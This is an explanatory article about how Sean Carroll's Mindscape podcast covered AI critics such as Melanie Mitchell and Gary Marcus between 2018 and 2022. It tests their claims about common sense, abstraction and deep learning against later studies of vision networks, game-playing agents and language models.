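# AI on Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast: the launch years and the interviews with Mitchell, Russell, Marcus and Pearl

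## What was Mindscape, and when did its AI guests appear?

*Mindscape* is an interview podcast that the physicist Sean Carroll, then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), started in July 2018. In most episodes he talks for an hour or more with one guest about that guest's field, and AI was one of dozens. Between October 2019 and May 2022 he gave full episodes to four researchers who thought, for different reasons, that AI was on the wrong course: the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Judea Pearl, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Much of what they said concerned deep learning, the training of neural networks (programs of many simple connected units) on large amounts of data.

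Of the four, only Mitchell appeared in the podcast's first two calendar years. Carroll released her interview on 14 October 2019, Russell's on 27 April 2020, Marcus's on 14 February 2022 and Pearl's on 9 May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so all four spoke before most people had conversed with a neural network.

### The launch

A short welcome episode came out on 2 July 2018. The first four interviews came out over four days, starting on Monday 9 July with the psychologist Carol Tavris, followed by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, the historian Alice Dreger and the scholar of religion Anthony Pinn. In the welcome post on the Mindscape site, Carroll had guessed that he would release an episode every two weeks, or every week if things went very well. From 16 July, a new one appeared nearly every Monday.

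Carroll had enjoyed asking philosophers, biologists and other experts what they thought for his book *The Big Picture* (2016). Once he finished it, he had "no more excuse to knock on people's doors", he told Physics Today in *Cosmologist Sean Carroll on podcasting* (2019), and a podcast gave him one. For an earlier book, on the Large Hadron Collider, he had needed to collect funny stories from physicists. He told Caltech Magazine, in *Sean Carroll Versus the “Science Silo”*, that this was a journalist's skill he did not quite have, so he focused the podcast mostly on ideas rather than life stories. In *Mindscape Podcast*, a post on his blog, he wrote that much of his motivation was the chance to talk about things other than physics. In *About Mindscape*, he gives the goal as breaking down barriers between disciplines.

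Carroll is a physicist, not an AI researcher, and he brought his own views to the AI episodes. He told Caltech Magazine that in most interviews he ends up telling the guest what he thinks as a physicist. With Mitchell, he described his grasp of neural networks as "medium-level" and sided with her against researchers who want machines to learn everything from data. Late in the conversation he said he would argue for deep learning for a while, for the sake of discussion. None of the four guests had made a career of deep learning either, so in these episodes Carroll was interviewing critics of the field with whom he was already inclined to agree.

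### Minds and machines before Mitchell

The podcast reached the subject of AI through episodes about the mind. The neuroscientist David Poeppel talked about thought, language and the brain on 24 September 2018. On 19 November, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh talked about embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on having a body. Carroll and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed machine minds at some length on 3 December.

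Chalmers coined the phrase "the hard problem of consciousness" for the question of why physical processes in the brain come with any subjective experience. In *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, Carroll asked him about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. Chalmers answered that no machine was "remotely close" to passing. Ten weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs. Chalmers also thought that passing the test would not settle whether the machine felt anything, and that this question matters a great deal because the answer would decide whether people may treat an AI as they treat other machines. But he saw no barrier in principle to a conscious machine. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon parts that do the same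 job, the result would be a machine that functions exactly as the person did. Chalmers holds that the person's consciousness would remain throughout, because the alternative, that it fades or vanishes during the replacement, raises other problems.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took nearly the opposite view in Carroll's *Roger Penrose on Spacetime, Consciousness, and the Universe*, on 7 January 2019. He started from a result of Kurt Gödel's. For any set of proof rules that a computer could follow, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that the rules cannot prove, but that must be true if the rules produce only truths. Someone who trusts the rules can see that the statement is true, so Penrose concluded that human understanding is not a computation. He then looked for something in physics that a computer could not simulate, and found one candidate in the collapse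 of the wave function, when a quantum system spread over several possibilities settles into one.

The argument is weak because it relies on trusting the rules. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules never contradict themselves, and a person whose reasoning followed fixed rules might be unable to establish that about their own, so they could be a computer without knowing it. The argument also has little bearing on what Mitchell said nine months later. She told Carroll that she thinks of people as "kind of fancy machines", and her doubts about AI concerned the methods of the time.

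### Derek Leben and the ethics of robots

The first episode title in Mindscape's *Podcast Archives* to mention artificial intelligence is *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, released on 21 January 2019. Leben was a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown. Carroll wrote in the episode notes that a machine that leaves the closed world of games for the world of human actions has to make choices in unclear circumstances, so it has to learn to be ethical. The question for Leben was which ethics to teach it.

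Leben had answered in a book, *Ethics for Robots* (2018). In *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben*, an episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast, Byford (2018) summarised the book as a case for building autonomous systems on John Rawls's contractarianism, with applications to vehicles, medical technologies and weapons. Contractarians hold that a rule is right if people would agree to it under fair conditions. When Byford (2021) reposted the interview, he picked out two of Rawls's ideas from it. One is the original position, an imagined negotiation in which nobody knows which person in the situation they will turn out to be. The other is maximin, the policy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Rawls argued that a negotiator who might turn out to be anybody, and who doesn't know the odds, will choose by maximin.

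Leben worked out the idea for self-driving cars in "A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles". The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre that self-interested negotiators in the original position would accept. Suppose three people are in danger. If the car goes straight, one has a 20% chance of living and the other two have 95% each. If it swerves, each has a 60% chance. Going straight saves more people on average (2.1 against 1.8), but swerving gives the worst-off person a better chance, so a car following maximin would swerve.

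Many people will find that result attractive, but they may like it less if going straight gives the person in most danger a 59% chance and the other two 99%. Maximin still requires the car to swerve, which raises one person's chance by a single percentage point and lowers each of the others' by 39. This is the usual complaint against maximin, and it applies to any machine that follows the rule strictly. In its favour, the approach gives a definite answer that an engineer can program, and it does not let a car sacrifice one person because the total comes out higher.

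The algorithm also needs a list of who is on the road and how likely each of them is to live, which the car has to get from its own sensors. Carroll made a similar distinction when he introduced Mitchell in October. He said the podcast had already covered ethical obstacles, such as what a self-driving car should do, and he now wanted to ask about the obstacles to building human-level AI at all. Leben discussed only the ethics. He now teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote *AI Fairness* (2025), according to The Road to Accountable AI's *All of Us are Going to Become Ethicists*.

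Two more episodes that spring were about robots. Adrienne Mayor discussed robots in ancient mythology in the episode of 1 April, and Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab discussed people's connections with robots in the episode of 13 May. After Mitchell's episode, Carroll and the musician Grimes talked about AI and digital personae in an episode of 18 November that was mainly about music. The guest on 2 December was the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, and wrote *Life 3.0*, a well-known book on the subject. But Carroll billed their conversation, *Max Tegmark on Reality, Simulation, and the Multiverse*, as one about physics. Of the 77 numbered episodes that Mindscape had released by the end of 2019, only Leben's and Mitchell's have artificial intelligence in the title.

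### Four guests with four books

Carroll told Physics Today that people with a new book tend to volunteer as guests, and that he usually declines. Each of the four AI guests had a recent book for general readers, whether or not they had volunteered. Pearl's came out in 2018, and the other three came out within about six weeks of one another in September and October 2019.

| Guest | Episode date | Book | OpenAI's language models at the time |
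|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | 14 October 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) | GPT-2, with the full version still unreleased |
| Stuart Russell | 27 April 2020 | *Human Compatible* (2019) | GPT-2, a month before GPT-3 |
| Gary Marcus | 14 February 2022 | *Rebooting AI*, with Ernest Davis (2019) | GPT-3 |
| Judea Pearl | 9 May 2022 | *The Book of Why*, with Dana Mackenzie (2018) | GPT-3 |

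Each book describes something that the AI of the day lacked. For Mitchell it was common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without thinking about it. Pearl complained that machines learned from data without any notion of cause. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules, as Carroll (2022) told his listeners in *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*. Russell worried about machines that pursue a fixed goal that people have specified badly. Carroll also brought up Pearl's complaint about cause and effect in *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, two and a half years before Pearl was a guest.

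The last column of the table matters for judging them. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI held back the full version until that November because it feared misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. When Mitchell and Carroll discussed machines that talk, their usual example was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Marcus and Pearl had written their books in the same period, but they came on the podcast when GPT-3 had been out for almost two years, so they had much more to explain. After ChatGPT's release, Carroll returned to the subject with other guests, including the philosopher Raphaël Millière. By then he was writing, in *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*, of language models with a "remarkable ability to carry on human-like conversations".

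### Perceptrons, deep learning and symbolic AI

Mitchell gave Carroll a short history of neural networks, and the arguments of all four guests are easier to follow with it in hand. It begins in the 1950s with the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his perceptron, a crude model of a nerve cell. A perceptron takes in some numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which might be the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold θ:

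output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The perceptron was remarkable because it could learn. Its weights start out random and change only when it gets an example wrong. Every weight then moves by a small step, wᵢ → wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ, where y is the output, t is the correct answer and η sets the size of the step. The threshold shifts in the same way. Rosenblatt built perceptrons in hardware, as large machines with tangles of wire. They learned to recognise handwritten characters, though not very well, and he promised much more.

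Mitchell says that around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert "stomped upon" those promises (their book, *Perceptrons*, dates from 1969). They proved that a perceptron cannot learn some things however much data it gets. In the standard example, a perceptron looks at two pixels and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is lit. When only the first is lit, the total is w₁, so w₁ must be greater than θ. By the same reasoning, w₂ must be greater than θ. When neither is lit, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so any weights that give the right answer in these three cases wrongly give "yes" when both pixels are lit.

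A hidden layer, a row of units between the input and the output, solves this. For the two pixels, one hidden unit can fire when at least one pixel is lit, and another only when both are. The output unit can then fire when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Mitchell's own example was handwritten digits, where a hidden unit might come to represent a loop, which can't be detected from any single pixel.

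Networks with a hidden layer were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule couldn't identify which weights had caused a mistake, and Minsky and Papert doubted that anybody would find a way to do it. Backpropagation solved the problem, and nearly all neural networks are still trained with it. The algorithm uses calculus to find the rate at which the network's error, E, would change with each weight. It works out these rates for the last layer first and passes them back a layer at a time, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: w → w − η ∂E/∂w. (A smooth curve has to replace the hard threshold, or there would be no useful slope to follow.) Mitchell dated the algorithm to the later 1970s. Versions of it existed by then, but it caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

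Deep learning is the same procedure with several hidden layers, far more data and much faster computers. In 2019 its best-known successes were in vision, where most systems were convolutional networks. Each unit in the lowest layer of such a network receives the pixel values from one small patch of the image, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. After training on enough images, these units respond to edges at particular angles, although nobody has programmed them to. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the brain's visual system that do the same.

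When Mitchell went back to the historical literature, she found that Minsky and Papert were worried about neural networks as a competitor to their own approach, now called symbolic AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write down explicit rules and logical statements, and the machine reasons with them. Mitchell's example was a driving rule that says to stop if there is a red light ahead. Anybody can read that rule and correct it if it is wrong. In a trained network, the same behaviour is spread over millions or billions of weights, and it is very hard to find out where. But symbolic AI requires programmers to think of all the rules in advance, and its programs tended to fail in situations the programmers had not foreseen.

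When Carroll interviewed Mitchell, neural networks were the leading approach to AI, at least in prestige and in products such as speech and face recognition. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had just received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. But they did not agree on what should come next. Mitchell recalled that at a conference after the award, Hinton was "incredibly optimistic" about deep learning, while LeCun said the field needed something different.

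## What did Melanie Mitchell say AI lacked in 2019?

Mitchell wrote her book because of a meeting at Google, about five years before the interview. Some of the company's AI researchers had invited Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and her former PhD adviser, and she went with him. Hofstadter told the room that AI terrified him, mainly because the things he valued most in human minds might turn out to be easy to automate with what he called "cheap tricks". He had some reason to fear this, because a program by the composer David Cope had written music in the style of Chopin, mostly by simple statistical pattern matching. When Hofstadter tried a piece on music theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, they couldn't tell it from real Chopin. The Google engineers expected human-level AI fairly soon and did not seem troubled by it.

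Mitchell told Carroll that she shared neither the terror nor the optimism about AI. She thought human-level AI was a long way off because machines had no common sense and could not form abstract concepts. Most of her evidence consisted of cases where a network gave the right answers until somebody made a small change that would not bother a person.

### Fire trucks, elephant skin and Breakout

Her first worry was that people see a network label faces correctly and conclude that it has learned to recognise faces, when it may have learned something else, such as a texture that happens to go with certain faces in the training data. She described an experiment in which researchers photoshopped fire trucks into strange positions, upside down or in the sky, and a network that had recognised them before got them completely wrong.

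She did not name the study, but it was probably *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn, Li and colleagues. They tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on pictures of 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic. It identified the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views. When they rotated and moved the objects at random, its accuracy for the median object fell to 3%. It labelled one oddly placed fire truck a fireboat, with 98% confidence. Rotating an object by eight to ten degrees could be enough to change a correct label to a wrong one.

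The 3% makes the classifier look worse than it was, since many of the random positions were far from the camera, where the object is small. The study also didn't test people on the same pictures. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and networks, asking them to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, and the best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%. Another network had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated pictures, which made the test harder for machines. The GPT-4 and Claude models tested also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images, scored 97.7%, so the weakness was still common in 2024 but nearly absent in one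 neural network.

Carroll himself said he had read that image-recognition programs identify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported this result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and had people and networks classify them. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

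The second half of that study gives Mitchell less support. The researchers repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, and trained the same kind of network on them. This network went by shape 81% of the time, even though nobody had built in a concept of shape. The original network had relied on texture because texture was enough to do well on its training images, and different data fixed most of the problem. But ordinary training still produces the texture bias. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks mostly went by texture, while networks trained with help from language shifted markedly towards shape.

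Mitchell's third example was Breakout, the Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Google's DeepMind had trained a program to play it at a superhuman level using only the pixels on the screen. When another group moved the paddle up two pixels, she said, the program could not play at all, because it had not learned the concept of a paddle as an object.

The likely source is *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), which differs from her account in important ways. The researchers, at a company called Vicarious, trained their own players with a DeepMind algorithm, A3C, and raised the paddle by "a few pixels". The A3C players then averaged 0.60 points, against 41.42 for Vicarious's own program, which received the screen already divided into objects and learned rules about how they affect one another. Giving A3C the same information about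 objects raised its score only to 11.10. But the paper gives no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so it doesn't show how far the players' scores fell, and Vicarious had a rival method to promote. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) gives that comparison for a separate test, in which a Breakout player that scored over 400 points on the normal game got at most 3 on slightly altered versions.

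This part of her case has held up best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took AI players trained on Atari games and tested them on easier versions. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. Every type of AI player did worse overall on the altered games, while people adapted far better. The AI players can rely on shortcuts that stop working when the game changes. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so a player can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and then starts to miss when the opponent stops moving. However, one type of network, IMPALA, still beat expert humans on average after the changes.

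### Driving, snowmen and Cyc

Mitchell thought the same weakness was holding back self-driving cars. People kept saying the technology was 90% of the way there, but every time a company put cars on real roads, "the real world bites back". Most driving is uneventful, but occasionally there is a tumbleweed in the road or a snowman beside it. A person knows at once that the snowman will not step into traffic, while a computer "has no way of knowing that", she said. Self-driving cars at the time also detected obstacles that weren't there, and braked a lot.

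Self-driving cars progressed faster than her account suggested. In October 2020, a year after the interview, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service with no driver in the car to the public in Phoenix. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Rare events still cause trouble. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars work within mapped areas and can get advice from remote staff when a scene is confusing. A company can therefore run a useful service without first solving common sense, which Mitchell's argument did not allow for.

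One way to give a machine common sense is to write it all down. Douglas Lenat started doing this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His staff enter facts as statements in a logical language, and the program deduces further facts from them. Mitchell's examples of common-sense facts were that every human has a mother, that a cup of coffee left in a cold room will cool, and that nobody can be in two places at once. From that last fact and the fact that Anna is in Paris, a program can deduce that she is not in Tokyo.

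Carroll mentioned an estimate that Cyc was about 5% complete. "I have no idea how he got that," Mitchell replied. "That seems crazy." She thought that nobody could list every proposition people know, and without such a list there is no total from which to calculate a percentage.

Gary Marcus defended the project when he came on the podcast in 2022. The following year he and Lenat published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which proposed combining Cyc with language models. Language models can produce plausible but false statements, while Cyc can give the chain of rules behind each conclusion, so each could make up for a weakness of the other. Mitchell's objection to the 5% figure doesn't apply to this proposal, since a list of facts can be useful long before it is complete. But language models now answer questions about cooling coffee without anyone having written the facts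 down in logic.

### If ABC becomes ABD, what does PQRS become?

For her PhD, Mitchell had built a program that solved puzzles of this kind, which Hofstadter invented. The puzzle gives one example of a change and asks for the same change to a different string. Several rules fit the example perfectly:

| Rule that turns ABC into ABD | What PQRS becomes |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | PQRT |
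| Replace the last letter with D | PQRD |
| Change every C to D | PQRS |
| Change any string to ABD | ABD |

Most people say PQRT. Logic alone does not favour that answer. Carroll compared the puzzle to the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which he described as the idea that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. To answer as people do, a solver has to describe the example at the right level of abstraction, using ideas such as "last" and "next" instead of "C" and "D". Mitchell thought that much of human thinking works this way. For example, Americans called the Iran-Contra affair "Irangate" because they saw it as another Watergate, although the events were very different. Such thinking depends on the concept of sameness, which she said deep networks could not manage "even in the simplest form".

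In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, with no special training, did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string puzzle. Critics suspected that it had seen similar puzzles on the internet, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this with made-up alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one alphabet, B and U trade places, so replacing the last letter of QRST with the next letter gives QRSB. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. On the hardest problems, all scores were low (26% for people, 20% for GPT-4).

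Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. To find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Answers like PQRD, which follow a valid but less abstract rule, made up 46% of its errors, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

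The model may have understood the analogy but lost its place in the alphabet. That is plausible for the letter strings, although Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked directly. Their other result, from grids of digits with one cell missing, is harder to explain this way. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, though it could identify where the gap was. Human scores did not fall.

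Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, later tested newer models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are about simple concepts, including "same" and "different". OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as rows of numbers, solved 77%, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%.

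The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked out the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. When o3 had coding tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People might also have used the code numbers if they had seen numbers instead of colours. Still, o3 gave the intended rule for most of the puzzles it solved, far more than Mitchell's remark about sameness would suggest.

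### Chess, Go and showing the work

Carroll told Mitchell that he had never been impressed by computers winning at chess and Go. He thought those games were the most obvious place for a computer to beat a person, and he was more impressed that people, who are so bad at calculation, could play them well at all. A machine that was good at soccer would impress him more. Mitchell answered that in the 1960s and 1970s very smart people had said AI would be solved if a computer could play chess like a grandmaster. She added that AI researchers complain that once a computer can do something, people stop saying it takes intelligence.

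Arguing the case for deep learning, Carroll suggested that a network might have to develop concepts if researchers judged it partly on how well it explained its answers. Perhaps, he said, they had been giving networks multiple-choice tests when they should have asked them to show their work. Mitchell agreed about the tests but thought explanation would be hard, since a machine would need its own concepts and some idea of what a person would accept as an explanation. She made the same point again on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021), joking that a face-recognition network could only justify its answer with the billions of numbers it had just computed.

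Companies have since built something close to what Carroll suggested. Reasoning models such as o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write out steps before they answer, which improves their results. On ConceptARC, o3's score rose from 68% to 77% when Beger and colleagues let it reason for longer. But developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so a model can earn the reward with steps that do not explain the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 drew pictures out of text characters, the final drawing often did not match the drafts in its reasoning. On ConceptARC, however, the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though a model could still have reached the grid some other way.

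### Language, chatbots and science

Mitchell made three claims in the interview that can be checked against later events. The first was that AI was much less advanced in language than in vision, because understanding language takes common sense and a huge amount of knowledge. That was fair in 2019, but the order has since reversed, at least on her own ConceptARC puzzles. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzle grids as pictures instead of numbers, its score dropped from 77% to 6%, or to 29% with coding tools. It often stated the right rule but still got the grid wrong, which means much of its trouble was in reading and reproducing the picture.

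She also said that twenty minutes with Siri would never convince anyone it was a person. Some chatbots had "passed" the Turing test with lenient judges, she said, by changing the subject or answering a question with a question. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges type with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular sort of young person, and 36% of the time without them. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that relies on the tricks Mitchell described, 23% of the time, so they were not simply easy to fool. Mitchell was right about Siri, and the test was shorter than her twenty minutes. But when Carroll asked her what AI would be like in 50 years, one of her predictions was "much better chatbots", which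 arrived in about three years.

Her third claim was that no machine had anything like the concepts that would let it do science "in any meaningful way". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mitchell was talking about the machines of 2019, and mathematics is not an experimental science. But her usual doubt, that a network can label a fire truck correctly for a bad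 reason, has little force here because Lean checks the reasoning. Either machines now have some of the concepts she meant, or they can do important research without them.

In recent work, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues allow for the second possibility. They accept that it can be desirable for AI to reason in ways that people do not, for instance when it looks for new patterns in scientific data. They want human-like abstraction mainly so that machines can cope with new situations and explain themselves to the people they work with. They write that "developing AI models that grasp the abstractions understood by humans will be essential" for that purpose.

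Mitchell's criticism of the field has changed less. In 2019 she told Carroll that academic AI research was "badly broken", because researchers got published by beating everyone else's score on a standard data set without explaining why the new system did better. The ConceptARC study similarly criticizes researchers who treat a high score as proof of the ability a test is meant to measure. The study did not cover models newer than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the 27% may not hold for the models of late 2026. Mitchell has since built a harder test with Beger and Yi in *PotARCin* (2026), which checks whether a model that can solve a puzzle can also use the same rule in other ways.

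## What did Gary Marcus and Judea Pearl say could not be learned from data alone?

Mitchell had collected cases in which a small change made a neural network fail. Gary Marcus, who came on the podcast in February 2022, had an explanation that he had first worked out while studying how children learn the English past tense, the subject of his 1993 dissertation. Most verbs follow a rule, which speakers can apply even to a new verb (Carroll's example was "podcasted"), but irregular forms like "went" have to be memorised. Marcus told Carroll that deep learning could manage the irregular verbs but was "not so great with the regulars", because it handles a new case by its similarity to old ones.

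### Why a network copies 1111 as 1110

Marcus's simplest example of a rule is the identity function, which gives back whatever goes in. Suppose a network with four inputs and four outputs is trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. People who see a few examples conclude that the output always equals the input, so they answer 1111 when given 1111, but the network answers 1110.

This happens because each output unit learns separately. The correct answer for the last unit was 0 in every example, so it learned to give 0. Rosenblatt's rule changes each weight by η(t − y)xᵢ, and the last input, x₄, was always 0, so the weights on that input stay at their random starting values and the network never learns how to respond to a final 1. Backpropagation leaves these weights unchanged for the same reason.

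Carroll pointed out that "the last digit is always 0" is a valid rule for the training data. Marcus was delighted and said nobody had asked him about this in 30 years. As with Mitchell's letter strings, several rules fit the data. Marcus thinks people are born inclined to look for rules that cover a whole class of things. He tested this on seven-month-old babies in the late 1990s. After hearing syllables in a pattern like "ga ti ga", they paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the same one ("wo fe wo").

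The copying failure depends on how the programmer wires the network, though. If every digit goes through the same weights, as every patch of an image does in a convolutional network, the network can learn the copying rule from the first three digits and will then get the fourth right. Language models also reuse their weights across positions in a text, and current ones copy unfamiliar strings without trouble. Marcus could fairly reply that sharing weights is a form of built-in knowledge, since the programmer has assumed that all positions work alike.

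### What should programmers build in?

Marcus objected to being called "that symbolic guy". He wanted hybrid systems, which combine a trained network with symbolic methods such as search or logic, and he thought researchers already had some without admitting it. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, neural networks suggest moves and estimate who is winning, while a search program looks ahead through possible replies. Without the search, he said, it "wouldn't be that good". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had carefully designed representations of three-dimensional geometry. OpenAI announced that a robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube, but a conventional symbolic algorithm chose which face to turn, and the neural network moved the fingers.

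Marcus also made the much stronger claim that a machine needs a framework for its knowledge, which must include at least space, time, causality and the idea that objects last. He drew partly on Immanuel Kant and partly on research on infants and animals. A baby ibex, for example, can scramble down a mountain before it has had time to learn the physics of slopes. His best guess was that humans are born with at least a dozen such abilities, though he said that nobody knows. He added that showing something can be learned does not show that people learn it, because they may have evolved to be born with it if that was safer.

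Many deep learning researchers think this is the wrong way to build AI. Their best-known argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton argued from the history of AI. Chess programs that relied on human knowledge lost out to massive search, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, he wrote, building in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, because computing power kept getting cheaper and only general methods could make full use of it. His examples of what to leave out include space and objects, two of the things Marcus most wanted to build in.

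AlphaGo partly supports both Marcus and Sutton. Search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends (learning is the other), so a program that combines them is consistent with his view. The question is whether such a program also needs human knowledge of its subject, and later versions of Marcus's examples have used less of it. He told Carroll that Go programs had built-in knowledge that rotating the board changes nothing. AlphaZero dropped this and played better. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped much of the earlier version's special geometry and predicts the positions of atoms directly. Still, both programs have some structure built in, and even Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution built in.

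### GPT-3 and the cranberry juice

Marcus described GPT-3 as "the mother of auto-complete", which predicts what might follow a prompt without understanding it. In one of his tests, a thirsty person has some grape juice, but not enough, and finds some cranberry juice, sniffs it and pours it into a glass. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus said this was because "die" often follows words like "sniffed" in the text GPT-3 had learned from. In other conversations with him, it generated the claim that it was a computer and, in the next sentence, that it was a person.

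Marcus also complained that GPT-3 produced toxic language and made up facts so fluently that readers might not notice. DeepMind had put ten or twenty people on the toxicity problem, he said, and they "came up dry". He did not expect any patch to work. A programmer can query a database for the number of people of a certain age, but GPT-3 kept no record of which people it was talking about or what it had claimed about them. He called GPT a brilliant, if unintentional, experiment on whether a machine could learn everything from words, and he thought the answer was no.

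Developers have since continued the experiment with much larger models, and patches have worked better than he expected. Two weeks before the episode, OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on its paid service. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training on people's ratings of its answers, and OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT. A current chatbot will not say that someone died from drinking cranberry juice, and it rarely contradicts itself within two sentences.

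Made-up facts have lasted longer, and Marcus was right that they would outlast GPT-3. In *AI Thinks Different*, a solo episode of the podcast, Carroll (2023) described asking ChatGPT to design a syllabus for a course on philosophical naturalism. The first reading on its list was an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. It sounded perfect for the course, but neither the overview nor the book exists. Carroll still found the syllabus useful because it reminded him of a topic he then added to his own.

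Marcus now says the field has been quietly taking his advice. In an interview with the World Science Festival, he argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, and not from making the model bigger. He counts this software as symbolic AI because it uses loops, conditional statements and Python interpreters. He is partly right, since language models do much better on some problems when they can run code. But if loops and conditionals are enough, almost any software is symbolic AI, which makes his claim very easy to satisfy. The model also writes much of the code itself. None of this supports the stronger claim that programmers must supply the ideas of space, time and lasting objects before a machine can learn about the world.

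### What listens to what

Marcus also listed causality, a subject on which Judea Pearl said he had a proof. Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Marcus put him in touch with Carroll. Carroll's interview with him, *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, came out in May 2022.

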